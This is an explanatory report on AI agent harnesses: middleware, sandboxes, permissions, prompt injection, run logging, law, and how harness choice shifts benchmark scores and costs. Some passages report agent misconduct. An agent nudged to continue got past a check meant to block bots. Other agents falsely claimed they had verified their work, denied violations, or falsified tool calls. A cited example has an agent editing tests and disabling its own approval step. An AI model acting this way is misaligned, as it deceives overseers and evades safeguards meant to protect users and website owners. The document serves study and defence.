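Long runs can still succeed. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 40 requests on 85 tasks in Nanobot, a small open-source harness, but never did so in the other six harnesses. Of those 85 runs, 51 scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and 19 received full marks. Some may have done the important work before the fortieth request, but a limit of 40 could have lowered the scores of the rest. However, with this model, Nanobot cost about three times as much per task as OpenClaw and earned full marks less often, so most of the extra requests did not improve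 the results.

When an agent reaches a call limit, LangChain lets the developer choose whether to end the run or raise an error. For tool calls, the developer can also block only the calls over the limit, so that the model can still write up what it has. This last option is usually the most useful to the person waiting for a result.

### Continuing after a cut-off reply

Every model call has a maximum output length, and a model that reasons at length can reach it before requesting a tool. A simple harness, such as Pi, ends the run when a reply contains no tool call. OpenHands keeps the run going, and openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning in the history and prompts the model to continue.

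openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way in *Finding the Right Fit*, and 48 of them went on to score above zero. That does not mean that resuming rescued 48 tasks. Two of the three benchmarks give partial credit, and some of the runs may already have produced something that would have scored. In the six pairs of Kimi runs that the researchers compared between openJiuwen and Pi, resuming decided the outcome in two. Continuing after a cut-off costs little and has an obvious purpose, so it is one of the easier pieces to justify.

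Continuing after a reply that the model ended on purpose is riskier. When a round ends without a marker that the task is complete, openJiuwen sends a generic message telling the model to continue with the original task. On one web task, GPT-6 Astra reached a check meant to block automated programs. In openJiuwen, Pi and DeepSeek Harness, it stopped and asked the user to take over. Pi and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, and it scored 0. openJiuwen sent its message twice, after which the model got past the check, completed the task and scored 1.

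The message went out on 9 of the model's 120 tasks in TUA-Bench, and this task was the only one where it led to a better result than both other harnesses. The highest-scoring run was therefore the one that most users and website owners would consider the worst of the three. The harness sends the same generic message whether the work is unfinished or the model was right to leave a step to a person. The researchers propose giving the model an explicit way to report that a step needs a human, and adding a rule that makes the harness accept that report.

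### Checks before the agent finishes

A completion check runs when the model tries to end its work. The simplest kind looks for something concrete, such as a missing file. Wang and colleagues tested one in ZeroClaw that sends the model a single reminder if the answer file does not exist. On questions about long patient histories, it raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score from 0.42 to 0.51 over 69 paired runs, or about six more correct answers. (These runs form a separate test, so their scores are not comparable with those in the main study.)

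The check worked because the model often had the right answer but had not saved it. This is a common failure. On the patient histories and clinical calculations, harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent answered at all than in how often its answers were right.

The same kind of check in Hermes did not help GPT-OSS-120B. The model submitted four answers after a reminder, and all four were wrong. Its average score over 23 pairs was lower with the check (0.52) than without it (0.65), but the difference came from runs that had diverged before any reminder. A submission check can help a model submit an answer it already has, but it cannot improve that answer.

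Prompting the model to recheck its work is more ambitious and has a weaker record. openJiuwen prompts the model to go through every requirement before it finishes. With Kimi K3, it did so on 54 of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks. The prompt led to extra testing but did not decide the outcome of any matched pair that the researchers read.

They also reviewed the 45 tasks that this pair failed. In 35 of them the agent wrote a final report, and in all 35 reports it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three cases the agent had seen a discrepancy but blamed it on something else, such as a fault in its own test, and the official tests failed on those same points.

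One task shows why asking the agent to check again was not enough. Kimi had to design a simple game console whose video output matched a reference image exactly, but it did not have the reference, so it wrote its own test. It made some repairs, but a small mismatch remained. Kimi then compared frame 40 of the console's output with frame 60 of its own model of the console, found no difference and declared success. When asked to check again, it took seven more steps using the same faulty test. In the official test, 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong. In DeepSeek Harness, the same model removed the remaining defect and passed.

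Checks of this kind also tend to miss omissions. In a *Harness-Bench* task about collecting application documents, GPT-5.6 Luna in Hermes downloaded a revised CV but overlooked a declaration that was still valid, so it recorded the declaration as missing and sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder. It later verified the files it had selected and found nothing wrong, because the records agreed with one another. To find the mistake, it would have had to compare them with the original messages.

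A completion check is most useful when it uses evidence the agent did not produce, such as an existing test suite or a list of the files the user asked for. Without such evidence, another round of self-checking mostly makes the run more expensive.

### LangChain's 13.7-point improvement

The best-known claim for middleware comes from LangChain itself. In *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, Trivedy (2026) reports raising Deep Agents' score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about 12 more of the 89 tasks, with the model fixed at GPT-5.2-Codex.

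The team used agents to read the records of failed runs, summarised the causes and changed the harness to address them. In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. The new version had a completion check that prompted the model to test its work against the task description. It also included the detector for repeated edits, a component that listed the folders and installed tools at the start, and warnings about the remaining time.

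The 13.7-point gain is probably larger than chance would produce. *Evaluating Deep Agents CLI on Terminal Bench 2.0* (Trivedy and Yurtsev, 2025) reports two earlier runs of the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 44.9% and 40.4% with nothing changed between them. The gain is about three times that difference, though two runs give only a rough idea of how much scores vary.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from middleware, because the team also rewrote the system prompt and changed how much the model reasoned at each stage. With the highest reasoning setting throughout, the agent scored only 53.9% because it ran out of time on many tasks, while one setting lower it scored 63.6%. The reasoning setting alone could change the score by almost ten points, and the post does not give the setting used for the original 52.8%.

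The team also tuned the harness on the same 89 tasks it reported results on, without a separate set to test whether the changes carried over. Trivedy warns that changes can fit particular tasks too closely. The time warnings suit a benchmark with strict deadlines, and he notes that everyday coding rarely has them. LangChain also sells the tool the team used to analyse the failures, so it has an interest in the result.

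This is a single case from a vendor, and it supports reading failed runs more than it supports any particular piece of middleware. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% in an earlier version of the harness, a result Trivedy attributes to not having done a similar round of tuning for Claude. He also expects better models to make guards such as the loop detector unnecessary. Runkle makes a similar prediction for summarising and tool selection, but not for rules that an organisation must enforce every time, such as removing personal data before it reaches the model.

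## What can a harness enforce and record that an instruction cannot?

A user who does not want an agent to delete files outside the project can write that rule in AGENTS.md or have the harness block such deletions. The written rule becomes part of the context $c_t$, so it only affects what the model is likely to request. The block belongs to $U_h$, the procedure that carries out requests, and applies whatever the model writes. Middleware around the tool call is one place to put the block.

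### How often agents follow written rules

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions from such files with the code changes that agents submitted. The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time the instructions applied, and never followed 37.3%. The share never followed is probably higher, because most of the checks were lenient. Agents may also do some of these things without being told, so the 54.4% figure does not show that the files caused the compliance.

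An agent may never read the rules it is supposed to follow. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects that have rules for AI-written contributions. The agents opened the relevant file in 12 of 347 runs. When the prompt quoted a prohibition word for word, three of the agents never refused the work, and the fourth refused 10% of the time. Rules that only added a step had more effect. When the prompt quoted a rule requiring disclosure of AI use, two of the agents disclosed it in about three-quarters of runs.

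Instructions can also disappear from the context during a run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 38 of them the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 compaction had removed the instruction from the context, so no model could have followed it. These counts show how instructions fail but not how often, because people report failures rather than successes.

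*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) compares instructions with enforcement directly. The agent in the study writes briefings on Korean companies and must not reveal internal identifiers or recommend buying or selling shares. Ahn and Kim ran each version of the agent 120 times, always with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model.

| Enforcement | Violations that reached the reader | Runs with a usable answer |
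|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 30 | 120 |
| Separate filter that can redact or refuse | 0 | 88 |
| Built-in check that replaces a faulty answer with one assembled by code | 0 | 120 |

The instructions were enough for ordinary questions but failed in all 30 runs in which the user tried to provoke a violation. A newer model might resist such attempts better. The built-in check also benefited from the briefings' fixed structure, which code can fill in without the model. Many tasks lack such a structure.

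Code can enforce only what it can check. No exact test can tell whether a reply flatters the user, and *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) accepts probabilistic methods for rules like a ban on flattery. But developers also leave easily checked rules to the model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found 268 such rules in 27 systems that appeared only in the prompt, including limits on the length of a list.

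Many rules fall between these extremes because they depend on what has already happened in the run. *ActPlane* (2026) examined instruction files in 64 projects and reports that 74% of the rules depend on context that nobody can specify in advance. Its system handles some of these by having the operating system block a commit until the tests have passed.

### One deletion and the limits it meets

Suppose an agent finds a stray file named `~` in the project and requests `rm -r ~` to remove it. In a Unix shell, an unquoted `~` stands for the user's home folder, so the command would erase the user's documents. Zhong and colleagues' reports include a real case. An instruction to delete nothing outside the project would not have prevented this, because the model was trying to delete a file inside the project.

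The harness refuses calls to any tool that is not on its allowed-tool list. It can also restrict a file tool to certain folders. These restrictions do not apply to a shell, which can delete files without the file tool, and this gap contributed to 77 of the 290 reports. Most harnesses therefore check shell commands against a list of patterns to allow, refuse or ask about. But a filter that blocks `rm` does not stop a Python script from deleting the same files.

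If the harness asks for a person's approval, it pauses and displays the command. An attentive user might notice the `~` in a deletion command, but if the same deletion were inside a script, the user would see only a request to run the script.

A sandbox works at a lower level. The operating system limits which folders the agent's commands can access, so if the project is the only writable folder, any command that tries to delete files outside it fails. The agent can still destroy the user's work in the project without leaving the sandbox, which is why *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes permissions and sandboxing as separate components. Approval rules also have a limit, since they cannot contain a program that has already left the sandbox.

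Network limits restrict which servers the agent's commands can reach, so they can block a deletion in online storage but not a local one. If the agent needs that storage for its task, the connection has to stay open, and the last limit is the credential that gives the agent access to the service. A narrow credential might allow reading one folder and nothing else. The service would then refuse the deletion even if every limit on the user's machine had failed.

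Zhong and colleagues compared how six harnesses handle files by default. The middle columns cover the built-in file tools, and the last covers shell commands.

| Harness | Writing inside the project | Access outside the project | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
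| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to rerun it outside. If the sandbox blocks `rm -r ~` and the user accepts that offer, the command runs without the sandbox's protection.

### A limit that existed only in the prompt

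A sandbox protects only if it is configured correctly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended. It also faulted the models' reasoning and regards isolation as only one of several necessary layers of protection.

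The statement about internet access did not enforce the limit it described. Because it was false, it also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. A harness can avoid both problems by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the run. It can then block the run if the attempt succeeds, and use the result to write the prompt's description of the environment.

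### Approval by habit

Reviewing permission requests takes time and attention, and people stop reading them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the harness's requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most requests are harmless, so the 97% approval rate could reflect good judgement.

A controlled experiment makes habit the more likely explanation. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but that does not explain why refusals became rarer with more requests.

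People also approve requests because they have a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust and suggests that approval requests show whether the user could undo the action. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Some of them may have moved from checking each step to watching the whole run.

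### Ways to ask less often

With a sandbox, the harness can run commands without asking the user unless a command needs something outside the sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that a sandbox also takes upkeep, since someone has to configure each new capability.

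Another option is to make actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. If the agent had access to the home folder, running `rm -r ~` would empty only the agent's view of that folder. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can restore them.

With YoloFS, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and needed fewer responses from the user. Undoing a change does not help once a password has leaked, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

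The third option replaces the person with an automatic reviewer. In Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most plans since August 2026, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers. The experiment did not measure how often the classifier blocks harmless commands.

Auto mode is only partly enforcement in the strict sense. The harness always runs the classifier and the working model cannot skip it, but the classifier is also a model, and its judgement is sometimes wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A fixed rule is better when it can express the limit, and the classifier is useful for the many cases where no fixed rule can.

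Anthropic's documentation says that when Claude Code runs unattended, it denies tool calls that need approval unless the user has set a rule or hook that allows them.

### Why tool results can carry hostile instructions

A model receives the user's request, the system prompt and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. The harness can label the parts, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat one part as instructions and another as information. Anyone who can write a web page, an issue report or a file that the agent will read can therefore include text that looks like an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and it was a cause in 21 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports.

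A warning in the system prompt to ignore such text is another instruction that the model may not follow. Enforced limits reduce what a misled model can do, so an agent without access to a password, for example, cannot reveal it.

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test this in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. In Codex, 19.0% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when the harness allowed everything, and 5.8% succeeded when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. The model was the same, so the permission setting prevented more than two-thirds of the successes. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of the resistance came from the models. Anthropic stands to gain from the comparison between companies, but not from the finding that Codex's reviewer helps.

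### What a run's record should hold

An agent's account of a run is not a reliable record. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested a banking agent on rules of conduct and found that 26% of its violations were invisible in the conversation because the agent denied what it had done. The harness should therefore record each action where it is carried out, including the request, the permission decision, the command that ran and its result.

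A log of actions still leaves out which limits were in force. Gertler and colleagues propose a record of the configuration, divided into eight components:

- orchestration and planning
- context and memory
- tool and action interfaces
- operational knowledge, such as instruction files and skills
- sandboxing
- the permission model
- verification, evaluation and observability
- execution runtime and lifecycle management, such as retries and timeouts

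The record also includes the model's name and version. The proposal is to keep five linked records, because a harness can change between releases and during a run. The examples in this table are invented and build on the case of the deleted home folder.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| What ships at release | Version 2.0, with the sandbox on by default |
| What may change, and on whose authority | The user may switch the sandbox off; the agent may not |
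| Configuration at the start of the run | The model's exact version; sandbox on |
| Material changes during the run | At 14:10 the user switched the sandbox off so that a build could finish |
| Configuration and outcome at the end | Sandbox still off; home folder deleted |

The fourth record shows that the sandbox was off. With only the release record, an investigator would conclude that it had failed. The fourth record would also identify the configuration behind a benchmark score. A change is material if it alters any of the eight components, the choice of model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes.

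The fourth record matters most for agents that can edit their own harness. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off approval for that tool. Each step could look minor on its own.

An agent that can disable an approval step might also leave the change out of the record. The harness should therefore store the record where the agent cannot write, and someone should compare it with the configuration in force. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI evaluations from July 2026 in which about 7% of the transcripts examined contained falsified tool calls.

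The proposal is untested, and its eight components come mainly from coding agents. Claude Code does not produce the last three records, but its logs contain enough information to partly reconstruct them.

### What the law requires

None of the EU, Colorado, California and South Korean laws that Gertler and colleagues reviewed prescribes a common record of this kind. The EU's AI Act specifically requires logging, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. That requirement doesn't cover most ordinary coding work.

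Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The logging duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the text.

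The Act lets the provider decide most of what the log contains. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, as Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. A lender's log could meet the requirements without showing which search, tool call or model response led to a loan refusal. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months.

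Since 2 August 2026, people affected by certain high-risk decisions have had a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but for sixteen months from that date the Act does not oblige anyone to keep the logs that might support the explanation. A European standard on logging is in preparation and could specify what the logs must contain, but the draft is not public.

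## Why run one harness with many models, and what does it take?

A team that has set up tools, permissions and logs in one harness has to redo much of that work if it moves to another. A model-agnostic harness lets the team change the model and keep the rest. How useful this is depends on how often people need to change models and how much of the harness still works properly with the new model.

### A model withdrawn after three days

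Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred access for foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days later (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and access returned on 1 July.

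Any agent that could call only Fable 5 was out of service during that time. But the order covered just two models, so a Claude Code user could go back to an older Claude model without changing harness. The case is good evidence that users need to be able to change models at short notice, but weaker evidence that they need models from several developers. That need would be greater if an order or a long outage affected all of one developer's models.

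Users also have little basis for predicting the next withdrawal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, notes that the government had still not published its framework in October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

Automatic switching between models can create a legal problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note on the order, warns that a company's duties may extend to autonomous agents and internal tools that send requests to a controlled model. If they do, a harness that picks models automatically would need a rule about who may use each model.

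### Replacement, price and shared work

Developers also replace models routinely. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, and one of the seven, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was DeepSeek's replacement for another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A replacement can require new code even when it comes from the same developer. According to OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling*, GPT-6 Astra supports tool calls only through the newer of OpenAI's two main interfaces, while GPT-5.6 still supports them through the older one.

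Price is a more everyday reason. ServiceNow and Uber had used up their AI token budgets for the year by May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The savings from a cheaper model depend on the work, as *Finding the Right Fit* shows with its runs of five models in Pi. Scores are out of 100.

| Model in Pi | TUA-Bench score | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench 4 score | Cost per task |
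|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.4 | $0.64 | 60.3 | $4.66 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.8 | $0.28 | 11.1 | $7.73 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.2 | $0.59 | 30.2 | $20.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.6 | $0.10 | 6.3 | $1.47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.6 | $0.25 | 31.7 | $5.98 |

On TUA-Bench's general terminal tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5 at about a sixth of the cost. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, it was the cheapest per task attempted but solved only four of the 63, at $23 per solved task. GPT-6 Astra solved 38, at less than $8 per solved task. Each model attempted each task once, and provider errors interrupted 25 of Kimi's attempts on Terminal-Bench 4, so its score there probably understates its ability.

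Figures like these suggest giving easy work to a cheap model and hard work to a strong one. Earendil mentions a related use, in which a harness calls different models within one agent loop because they are good at different things. *Finding the Right Fit* reports a similar case, from running DeepSeek V4 Pro in openJiuwen on ALE-CLI, a benchmark of professional work. The model does not accept images, so DeepSeek's service passed 343 calls, across four tasks, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. However, the reason for the switch was ability rather than cost, and the service made it rather than the harness.

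The last reason is to compare models. A user can send the same request to several models and keep the answers and costs in one place. Using one harness removes differences in tools and instructions, but the ranking can still depend on which harness is used. In Pi, GPT-6 Astra solved twice as many Terminal-Bench 4 tasks as Claude Opus 5, whereas Claude was ahead in OpenHands.

### Limits on outside harnesses

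A harness may support a model but still be an expensive way to use it. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use flat-rate Claude plans in outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Users could still run Claude in those tools, but had to pay by usage, either through the API (the interface that programs use) or through a new "extra usage" option. The reason was economic, since a person might send a few hundred prompts a day while an agent can generate thousands of requests.

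The rules then changed repeatedly. In May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would again work with outside harnesses, but with a separate monthly credit. Anthropic's support page, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, says that the company paused this change on 15 June and that outside apps still drew on subscription limits. Three weeks later, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a post on a personal blog, quoted a warning in Pi that Anthropic billed such use per token, outside the plan's limits. The blogger's own use of Pi was billed that way. The support page's October update does not resolve this conflict, because it discusses only Anthropic's own tools. The update adds monthly API credits to some plans, which should also cover an outside harness that uses an API key.

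The terms for developers are clearer. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* tells outside developers to use API keys and bars them from offering a Claude.ai login in their own products or routing requests through their users' subscriptions.

These rules all left the API open to outside harnesses, but they weaken the price argument for portability, because a heavy Claude user may pay less for a subscription with Claude Code than for API use with a cheaper harness. In May, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex, which also draws users to a native harness.

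### One tool call in two formats

The translation layer converts between the harness's own record of a run and the format each developer's interface expects. Suppose the model wants to read `dates.py`. In OpenAI's newer interface, the request looks like this:

```
{"type": "function_call",
 "call_id": "call_01",
 "name": "read_file",
 "arguments": "{\"path\": \"dates.py\"}"}
```

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a different format, in which the same request looks like this:

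```
{"type": "tool_use",
 "id": "toolu_01",
 "name": "read_file",
 "input": {"path": "dates.py"}}
```

Tool requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both contain an identifier, a tool name and the arguments. OpenAI's arguments are a string that the harness has to parse, while Anthropic's are already structured data. A translation layer can turn either request into the same internal call, so the code that runs the tool, for example to read a file, doesn't depend on the model.

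The harness then has to return the result in the format the provider expects. OpenAI requires a separate item with the matching `call_id` and lets the harness choose how to format the text. Anthropic requires the result inside a user message, with an optional flag that marks it as an error. When a harness translates a failed call for OpenAI, it has to put the error in the text instead.

A request that looks correct can fail because it breaks a small rule. Anthropic's interface rejects a message that puts ordinary text before the tool result, so middleware that adds a note about the remaining time must put the note after the result. Calls to Anthropic's computer and browser tools carry an extra field, `toolset_name`, which the harness must repeat in the result. A translation layer that kept only the three fields common to both formats would drop `toolset_name`, and the interface would reject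 the result.

The layer can be separate from the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* reached all its models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through a common endpoint. Claude Code needs a compatibility layer to reach other developers' models, so Liu and Han used one for all of those models. A fault in that layer could be mistaken for a weakness in Claude Code or in the model.

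Outside research, some developers also run Claude Code with cheaper models, including OpenAI's, to save money, according to The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models*.

### What does not translate cleanly

**Reasoning.** Many models reason before they request a tool, and OpenAI requires the harness to send that reasoning back with the tool's result. OpenAI can return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the harness can store but not read, and another developer's model could not use it. If a harness changes models mid-run, it can pass on the messages, tool calls and results, but the new model may have to work out again why the previous one rejected an approach.

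**Caching.** A provider can reuse its computation for the beginning of an input if that part matches an earlier call, and usually charges less for it. The stored computation belongs to one model, so a change of model starts with an empty cache. Suppose a strong model charges $5 per million new input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones, and a cheap model charges $1 and $0.10. With a history of 100,000 tokens, and leaving aside output and new text, the next call costs $0.05 with the strong model. The first call to the cheap model costs $0.10, and each later one $0.01. Over $n$ steps, switching therefore saves money only if

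$$0.10 + 0.01\,(n-1) < 0.05\,n$$

which means three steps or more. (The prices are invented.) Giving the cheap model a subagent's job avoids most of this cost, because a subagent starts with a short history.

Harnesses also differ in how much of their input comes from the cache. In *Finding the Right Fit*, openJiuwen took 94 to 99% of its input tokens from the cache, compared with 49 to 77% for the other harnesses. It still cost more than Pi with every model on TUA-Bench, so a high cache rate does not guarantee a low cost.

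**Output limits.** A harness may not have the correct limits for a model it reaches through a custom endpoint. In that case, OpenHands caps each reply at 16,000 tokens by default, and the researchers had to raise this to 128,000. A lower cap cuts off more replies. OpenCode does not continue replies that are cut off, and Liu and Han link this to its low pass rate with Qwen3.8-27B.

A text-only model can't read a screenshot, so the harness needs to supply a description or use another model. DeepSeek's automatic substitution kept the runs going, but the score for DeepSeek V4 Pro on those four tasks therefore includes work by a second model. Anthropic also substitutes a model when a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, sending the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says its newest classifier flags harmless coding and debugging more often. A harness should therefore log which model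 answered each step, as well as which one the user selected.

**Effort settings.** Some interfaces let the caller choose how much a model reasons. Liu and Han set this to high for the two models that accepted such a setting, out of the seven they ran in all three harnesses. But the same label can mean different reasoning budgets in different harnesses, as *Finding the Right Fit* warns about its own runs.

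**Proprietary tools and schemas.** Anthropic's web search runs on Anthropic's machines, so a harness needs its own search tool for other models. OpenAI's built-in tool search works only with GPT-5.4 and later. Even an ordinary tool may need a different description for another provider's models. OpenAI's strict mode, which makes a request follow the tool's schema, requires every argument to be present, so the optional replace-all switch in Fan and colleagues' `edit_file` tool would have to become a required argument that can be empty.

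A translation layer can hide some of these differences by supporting only the features all the models share. That keeps the code simple but gives up features such as strict mode or preserved reasoning, which may be part of why the user chose the model. The better design passes these features through where they exist and has a fallback where they don't.

### Profiles for individual models

Even when translation is correct, the tools and instructions may not suit the model. Some harnesses therefore use profiles to select the prompt, tools and middleware for each model. A profile for Kimi K3 might provide separate tools for writing and editing files, because the model kept sending incomplete edits to OpenHands' editor but did not do so in openJiuwen. A profile for GPT-OSS-120B might keep a plan in view, because the model stopped much earlier without a plan.

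A model's general strength is a poor guide to which profile suits it. *Finding the Right Fit* argues that which support helps a model depends on the model's habits, and notes that openJiuwen has separate components for continuing a run, checking completion and reporting the time left, which developers can adjust.

A profile also can't cover a developer's whole family of models. Willison reports that newer Claude models sent malformed requests to Pi's edit tool, which older ones did not. A profile written for "Claude" would have applied an assumption based on the older models to the newer ones. Profiles need retesting with every new version, which soon becomes a lot of work for a harness that supports dozens of models.

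One objection is that a harness is no longer model-agnostic if each model has its own profile of prompts, tools and middleware, because it starts to resemble several native harnesses in one package. A new model has no profile at first, so its users get the general defaults, which may not suit it. Comparisons between models also become harder to interpret, because a high score may reflect how much work went into a model's profile. Deep Agents is a small-scale example, since LangChain tuned it with a GPT model and Trivedy attributed Claude's lower score to the lack of a similar effort.

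The objection is right about comparisons but too strict as a definition. Users of a harness with model profiles can still change models while keeping the same files, permissions, logs and interface, which is what most people want from portability. The best test is how the harness performs with a model that has no profile. openJiuwen did well on that test in *Finding the Right Fit*, which gave it the same tools and prompts for every model. Anyone who compares models using a harness with profiles should publish two sets of results, one with common settings and one with each model's profile.

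### What the shared standards cover

Three shared standards make parts of an agent's setup portable between harnesses as well as between models. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect harnesses to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that lists tools with their descriptions and argument schemas, and any harness that supports the protocol can use those tools. An issue tracker, for example, needs one server instead of a separate connection for every harness. AGENTS.md gives project instructions a standard file name, and the common skill format does much the same for written procedures.

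MCP standardises the connection between the harness and the tool, but not between the harness and the model, so the translation layer still has to convert each schema and call. The harness also determines how many tools to list. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 at the start of a turn, which a few large MCP servers can easily exceed. Hiding the rest behind a search tool can fail, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

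An AGENTS.md file or a skill is easy to move to another harness, but its effect may change. For example, a skill that tells the agent to start a subagent is of little use in a harness without subagents.

These three standards mainly cover tool interfaces and operational knowledge, two of the eight components into which Gertler and colleagues divide a harness's configuration. They do not provide a common format for compaction rules, permissions, sandbox settings, retries or completion checks. A team that moves its AGENTS.md file and MCP servers to a new harness therefore has to set up its safeguards again, and should test them before letting the agent work unattended.

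### Running, working well and keeping an advantage

"Supports many models" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence. The weakest claim is that the harness runs with another model, which a few successful tool calls are enough to show. Developers have shown this by running OpenAI models in Claude Code.

Showing that a harness works well with another model, beyond just running it, requires a full set of tasks and a comparison with other harnesses. OpenHands runs Kimi K3, but not well, since its loop detector ended many of the model's runs. Claude Code works well with several outside models by this standard, since its pass rates in Liu and Han's runs were close to those of mini-SWE-agent.

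The strongest claim is that a harness's advantage over another harness carries over to the new model. Testing this requires running both harnesses with both models. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a smaller, harder set of tasks. A team that chose its harness because it did best with one model should therefore repeat the comparison when it changes models.

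## How much does changing the harness change scores and costs?

Leaderboard results suggest that the harness greatly affects scores. Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models that appeared on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with at least three harnesses each. The median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 13.6 points, and 14 of the 20 models had a gap of 10 points or more. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% to 76.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, GPT-4o scored 19.2% in one harness and 54.6% in another.

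Developers submit leaderboard entries with their own settings, budgets and model versions, so the harness is rarely the only difference between two entries. Studies that control more of these conditions have found anything from no detectable difference between harnesses to a difference of more than 40 points.

### What else changes along with the harness

Some harness comparisons also change the model. Guo and colleagues' table for SWE-bench Verified groups Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together and lists SWE-agent at 73.2% and mini-SWE-agent at 76.8%. But SWE-agent ran with Opus 4, while mini-SWE-agent ran with the newer Opus 4.5 and extended reasoning. With Opus 4, mini-SWE-agent scored 67.6%, which is 5.6 points below SWE-agent instead of 3.6 above.

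Other entries come from harnesses their developers tuned on the benchmark. The 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 came from Meta-Harness, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites a harness based on its results. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, applied the method to a small harness called GenericAgent. As in the original Meta-Harness paper, they tuned and scored the harness on the same tasks. The pass rate rose by 2.8 to 6.6 points, depending on the model, but they warn that it cannot be fairly compared with the pass rates of harnesses that were not tuned on those tasks.

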